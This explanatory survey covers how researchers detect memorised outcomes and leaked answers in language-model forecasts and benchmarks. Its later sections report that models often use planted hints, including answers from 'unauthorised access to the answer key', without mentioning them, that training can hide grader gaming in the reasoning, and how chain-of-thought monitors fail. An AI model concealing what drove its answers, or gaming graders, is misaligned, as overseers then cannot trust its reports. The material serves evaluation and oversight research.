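Finance researchers often ask a language model whether a headline is good or bad for a company's shares, then calculate what an investor would have earned by following its answers. A model that has memorized what the shares did next can appear to read headlines well.

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) tried to block this memory by replacing company and product names with "Blahblahblah". They tested GPT-3.5 on two collections of headlines, with a strategy that bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news. If the profits depended on memory, hiding the names should have reduced them. For headlines from the model's training period, average daily returns instead rose from 25.08 to 30.97 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in one collection and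 from 10.74 to 13.84 in the other. The increase in the first collection was only borderline significant.

Glasserman and Lin concluded that general knowledge about a company distracts the model from the headline and that this harm outweighed any benefit from remembering returns. The experiment measures only the net effect, so it doesn't show that the leak was small.

A model may also recognise a company after its name is removed. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, removed names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified a call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, along with its quarter and year.

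Telling a model to ignore what happened later doesn't work either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in each quarter, and told it to use nothing from after 2010. It was right 98.0% of the time for quarters between 2010 and its training cutoff, but only 40% of the time after that cutoff. The 40% is imprecise because few quarters had passed since the cutoff, but 98% is far too high for forecasts made without knowing the outcomes.

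### Models that stop at a fixed date

Researchers can keep a model from memorising outcomes by training it only on text from before a fixed date. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 12 small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion tokens. They then had the models classify 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean condition, a model with a cutoff in the year before the headline classified it, while in the other condition the 2024 model classified every headline.

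The clean forecasts had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20, compared with 3.65 for the 2024 model's forecasts. The return associated with a typical change in the model's rating rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points. Yan and colleagues' headline figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, measures how well the differences between the two sets of ratings predicted returns. The overall improvement was much smaller, and most of the apparent skill remained without hindsight.

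Clean models also show how well a model can guess without having seen the outcomes. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US growth in that quarter was above 2%. Models that could not have seen most of the outcomes still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, probably because they associated certain periods with strong growth. An evaluator who used 0.5, the AUC expected from random guessing, as the baseline would have mistaken this for memory. Six of seven ordinary models did significantly better than a series of clean ones, so those six probably remembered some outcomes.

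That memory had no measurable effect on actual forecasts. When the models read US central bank statements to help predict growth, hindsight changed the forecast error by a few percent at most. With 50 quarters of data, the test could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 9% to 13%.

### Asking for the outcome directly

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured recall separately for each forecast. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name and a date, with no headline, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They measured recall as the sum of the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down".

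The model gave a probability of about 0.9999 that Kodak's shares would go up on 29 July 2020, the day after news of a large government loan. The shares rose by as much as 318% that day. Recall almost disappeared after the model's December 2023 cutoff, never exceeding 0.0001 in 7,806 questions about 2024.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether recall made the headline forecasts look better, using 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. A rating one step higher (such as good instead of neutral) predicted a next-day return 0.141 percentage points higher when recall was zero, and 0.303 points higher when recall was complete. In a second test, the model used earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending. Its forecasts were again more accurate where recall was higher, though the effect was smaller.

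Another possible explanation is that headlines are easier to interpret on days with heavy news coverage, which are also the days the model remembers best. The 2024 data can't settle this because recall was close to zero for every company, which left nothing to compare. They do show that the model has some real skill, since its ratings still predicted returns it could not have memorised.

*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a currency portfolio entirely from a model's recall of past returns, then uses that portfolio as a benchmark to control for memory in the model's forecasts.

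### Why a good score doesn't prove a leak

Analysts can calculate a performance ceiling for poker and check whether a player's results exceed it, but nobody knows how predictable elections, wars or share prices are. An unusually good Brier score could therefore come from better reasoning or easy questions rather than knowledge of the outcomes. If each event in a set has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who always answers 5% has an expected score of 0.0475 without distinguishing between the events.

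Luck can also affect many questions at once. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who answers questions about US politics in 2025. If the forecaster assumes that one party will win the presidency, they will do very well on the whole set if that party wins and very badly otherwise. When evaluators test many models, the one with the best score may have made a bold assumption that happened to be right. Testing from several starting dates makes such luck less likely to last.

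### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

The most reliable way to prevent leaks is to collect forecasts before the outcomes are known. Metaculus and ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, both do this. The outcome itself then cannot leak, but the results take time to arrive, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one tested.

Small samples can also hide real differences in skill. In the earlier example, the expert's true advantage over the ordinary forecaster is 0.0225. If their errors are independent, an evaluator would need nearly 1,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage at the 5% level. The evaluator would need fewer questions if both forecasters tend to miss the same ones, and more if many outcomes depend on one event.

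Live tests also don't prevent copying. A model with web access can look up the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, and submit it as its own forecast. This is acceptable for showing that the system gives good forecasts, but not for showing that it reasons as well as the people who set the price. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the market price and measuring how much each system improves on it.

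By late 2026, the best AI systems were close to skilled human forecasters in live tests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, compared with 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), although this doesn't prove the teams are equally good. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

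Other live tests had similar results. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these agents, but the rankings are public.

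Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Live testing is harder for these questions because only one election result will happen, so forecasts that assumed another can't be scored.

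## Can a model's reasoning or internal activity show where its answer came from?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals a leak. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning about a Django bug included a detail missing from the task description. But a model can use a leaked answer and then write a convincing derivation that never mentions it. Researchers plant leaks themselves to measure how often this happens.

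### The hint experiment

The experiment has four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

As in a swap test, only one thing changes between the two runs. If the answer reliably changes with the hint, the model is using the hint, whatever its reasoning contains.

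Chen and colleagues ran this experiment with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, for 5,976 runs per kind of hint. One hint imitated a leak by presenting an answer obtained "through unauthorized access to the answer key database". It changed more answers than any other hint.

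| What the hint contained | Answers that switched to the hint | Share of these where the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| Answer that the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Opinion of a Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |

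Across these hints, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The latter acknowledged the unauthorised access 98.1% of the time. It was not clear that larger models disclosed their sources more often than smaller ones.

The rates also depend on how researchers run the experiment. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, and the AI judge that read the reasoning accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for the same model and only 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. An evaluator therefore can't apply a rate from one study to a different kind of leak.

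### Switches that happen by chance

A model sometimes changes its answer for no particular reason, and the new answer may happen to match the hint. In that case, the hint did not influence the answer, and the experiment wrongly counts the model as concealing an influence when its reasoning doesn't mention one.

Young's sixth hint gives a rough estimate of how often answers switch by chance. It added no text and only moved the target option to the first position, and 186 answers switched to that option. If chance caused about as many switches with the other hints, it would account for 29% of the switches to the model's supposed earlier answer but only 6% of those after the unauthorised-access hint. Removing 186 cases from the earlier-answer group would raise its acknowledgement rate from about 36% to 50%, which is still lower than the rates for the other hints.

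Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, reduce this problem by running each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. They then calculate

effect of the hint = p₁ − p₀,

where p₁ is the share of runs that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ is the share when it is absent. Suppose p₁ is 50% and p₀ is 20%. The effect is 30 percentage points, so the hint was responsible for at least 30/50, or 60%, of the hinted answers in the runs that included it. The model might have given the other 40% anyway. The calculation can't show which individual answers belong to which group.

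Selecting the questions with the largest effects introduces another error, because some of those effects are large only by luck. Guan and colleagues use 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to select questions and the other 12 to measure the effects. In their earlier analysis, one model's reasoning appeared to become less informative during training, but with the new method they found too few questions with a real effect to support that conclusion.

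### What silence is worth

Like a negative contamination test, reasoning that doesn't mention a leak is weak evidence that the model didn't use one if the model often fails to mention the leaks it uses. If there is initially a 50% chance that the model used a leak, and it never mentions a leak it didn't use, then finding no mention lowers that chance to about 17% for a model that mentions 79% of the leaks it uses, but only to about 43% for one that mentions 25%.

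Models may mention real leaks less often than planted ones, because most real leaks contain the right answer. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time. If a model treated leaked benchmark answers like those helpful hints, an evaluator who thought a leak was 50% likely would lower that estimate only to about 49.5% after seeing that the model didn't mention one.

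A correct hint is also harder to study, because a model that would have answered correctly anyway gives the same answer with or without the hint.

Training can make a model's reasoning less likely to mention the information it used. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that increased a model's use of hints, its reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Training that puts pressure on the reasoning text can have a similar effect. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a Google safety document about a small experiment of this kind, in which the share of grader gaming that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant. The experiment concerned grader gaming, but a model could learn in the same way not to mention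 its use of leaked answers.

Evaluators also need to read the reasoning, not just the final response. In a keyword search of Young's data, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

Models can give misleading reasoning even when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes tests without hints that check whether models justify the same answer to logically contradictory questions. Reasoning models generally did better than others but still sometimes gave reasons that did not match how they had reached the answer.

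A model's mention of a leak is much more informative than its silence, but the mention also needs checking. As earlier examples showed, a model can refer to a hint it never received or guess what a hidden test requires.

### Correct answers without written working

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers introduced tests for chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds of test. Intervention tests, like the hint experiment, check whether the monitor can find signs that a change in the input affected the model's behaviour. Process tests check whether it can find a valid route to a correct answer. Outcome tests check whether it can detect behaviour the researchers have identified separately, such as cheating on impossible coding tasks.

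These tests don't require the reasoning to describe everything the model computes. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model skips 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication, but a reader who knows that fact can still follow the working. To find the source of an answer, the evaluator needs only the steps or information that changed the answer.

If a model gives the correct answer to a long mathematics problem without showing any working, it may have memorised the answer. If the model does write out its reasoning, an evaluator can test whether the answer depends on it by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then having the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays correct, the model probably didn't depend on those steps, but it could have solved the problem internally instead of recalling the answer.

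That second explanation has become much more plausible. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on tests by the UK's AISI, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A correct answer to a 20-minute problem with no working would therefore have been a reason to suspect recall in those models, but it is weak evidence of recall in GPT-6 Astra.

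Evaluators can still treat correct answers without working as a sign of recall if they first measure how often the model solves new problems of the same difficulty without showing working. If it solves 70% of both the new problems and the benchmark this way, the missing working gives no reason to suspect recall. If it solves 70% of the benchmark but only 20% of the new problems, recall becomes a much better explanation for the benchmark score.

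Other results suggest that written reasoning will become less useful for tracing where an answer came from. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

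OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict ordinary text better after their initial training can also reason better without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how well a model can be monitored through its reasoning, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with better unwritten reasoning.

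A model that can leave something out may not usually do so. AISI's tests explicitly told models to omit certain content, and even recent models struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The 凤凰网科技 report notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in normal use.

Even when a model needs to write out its steps, it can leave out where a crucial fact came from. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates this general kind of failure, in which the answer depends on the written reasoning but the reasoning omits a key factor behind the answer. For example, a model might need several written steps to turn a leaked formula into an answer, but present the formula as common knowledge.

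### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the model from its activations. The probe doesn't depend on what the model writes.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to detect answers that came from a hint. They used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, four multiple-choice benchmarks and three kinds of hint. By comparing each model's answers with and without the hint, they divided the results into three main groups:

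- motivated, where the model switched to the hinted answer;
- resistant, where it kept its original answer despite the hint;
- aligned, where it chose the hinted answer both times.

For leaks, the most useful distinction is between motivated and aligned answers, which both match the hint, though only motivated answers depend on it. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether probes could tell the two apart in cases where a keyword search found no mention of the hint in the written reasoning.

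Probes that used activations from after the model had finished reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the full text. Other probes used activations from before the model had written anything to predict whether it would switch to the hint, and they did about as well as GPT-5 nano did with the full reasoning. The activations therefore contain useful evidence, but a more capable reader might find more in the text than GPT-5 nano did.

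The probes were tested on new questions from the same benchmarks they were trained on. Good results on these questions don't show that a probe would recognise a different kind of leak, such as an answer the model had memorised. A hint in the prompt and a fact stored in the weights may produce different activations.

To train a probe to separate recall from reasoning, researchers need examples whose source they know. They can train two copies of a model on the answers to different halves of a test, as Singh did in LeakScale, and train the probe on both copies. This prevents the probe from succeeding just by recognising difficult questions or familiar topics. The researchers should also test it on another benchmark and another model. Without such controls, the probe could fail in the same way as the contamination detectors that had learned to recognise dates instead of contamination.

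### Why finding a fact inside a model is not enough

A model can represent a fact without using it. Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes on activations from the end of the reasoning to identify which option the hint had pointed to. For two of the three models, the probes were right more than 86% of the time in every setting. They remained highly accurate even when the model had chosen a different option from the hinted one.

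The same difficulty would arise with a memorised benchmark. A probe might find the official answer in the activations of a model that recalled it but then solved the problem independently. It might also find the answer only because the model had worked it out.

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a recalled item by suppressing the item and running the model again. In the simplest version, they identify a direction v in the activations that represents the item, then remove that direction from the activation r:

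r′ = r − (r · v)v,

where v has length 1. For example, if r is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the edited activation is (0, 4). Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

If suppressing the item changes the answer, the item may have mattered, but the edit could also have damaged the model's reasoning in general. To test for this, researchers should remove an unrelated direction of similar strength and check that the answer stays the same. They should also try the original edit on new questions that the model can't have memorised.

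The timing of the edit also matters. A model that calculates 17 has to represent 17 by the time it answers, so suppressing that number at the end would disrupt both a calculated answer and a recalled one. Suppressing it before the written reasoning begins is more informative, because a model that needs the written steps hasn't calculated the answer yet. This test is less reliable for models that can solve the problem as they read it.

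When researchers plant a hint, they can copy activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. If the model returns to the answer it gave without the hint, the hint was influencing the answer through the activations they replaced. Young also mentions a method in which researchers make a model unlearn a reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. To apply this to a leak, they could make the model unlearn a memorised solution while trying to preserve its general skills.

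An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model worked independently. The model may store the same information in several places, or the chosen direction may capture only part of that information.

### Should internal evidence override a behavioural test?

The strongest reason to invest in internal methods is that they examine the process that produced the answer. A reliable intervention could show that a particular answer depended on a particular memory, which a benchmark score can't show. Internal methods will become more valuable if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

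Probes still depend on behavioural tests. Mirtaheri and Belkin could tell which answers came from the hint only by comparing runs with and without it. When a probe's result conflicts with a careful comparison like this, the comparison should usually take precedence, because it measures the effect of the information directly. Success on small models with planted hints also isn't enough reason to trust a probe's finding that a much larger model has not memorised a test.

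Internal evidence is most useful when the evaluator can't remove the information, as with an answer stored in a model's weights. Even then, a probe's result should count for little until researchers have tested the probe on known examples of the same kind of leak. An intervention that changes the suspected answers but not the answers to matched new questions would be much stronger evidence.

Outside evaluators can rarely run these tests on closed models, because they can't see or edit the activations. Many can't read the full reasoning either. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture. Developers have already shared internal models and their raw reasoning, under agreed terms, for a pilot risk assessment by METR.
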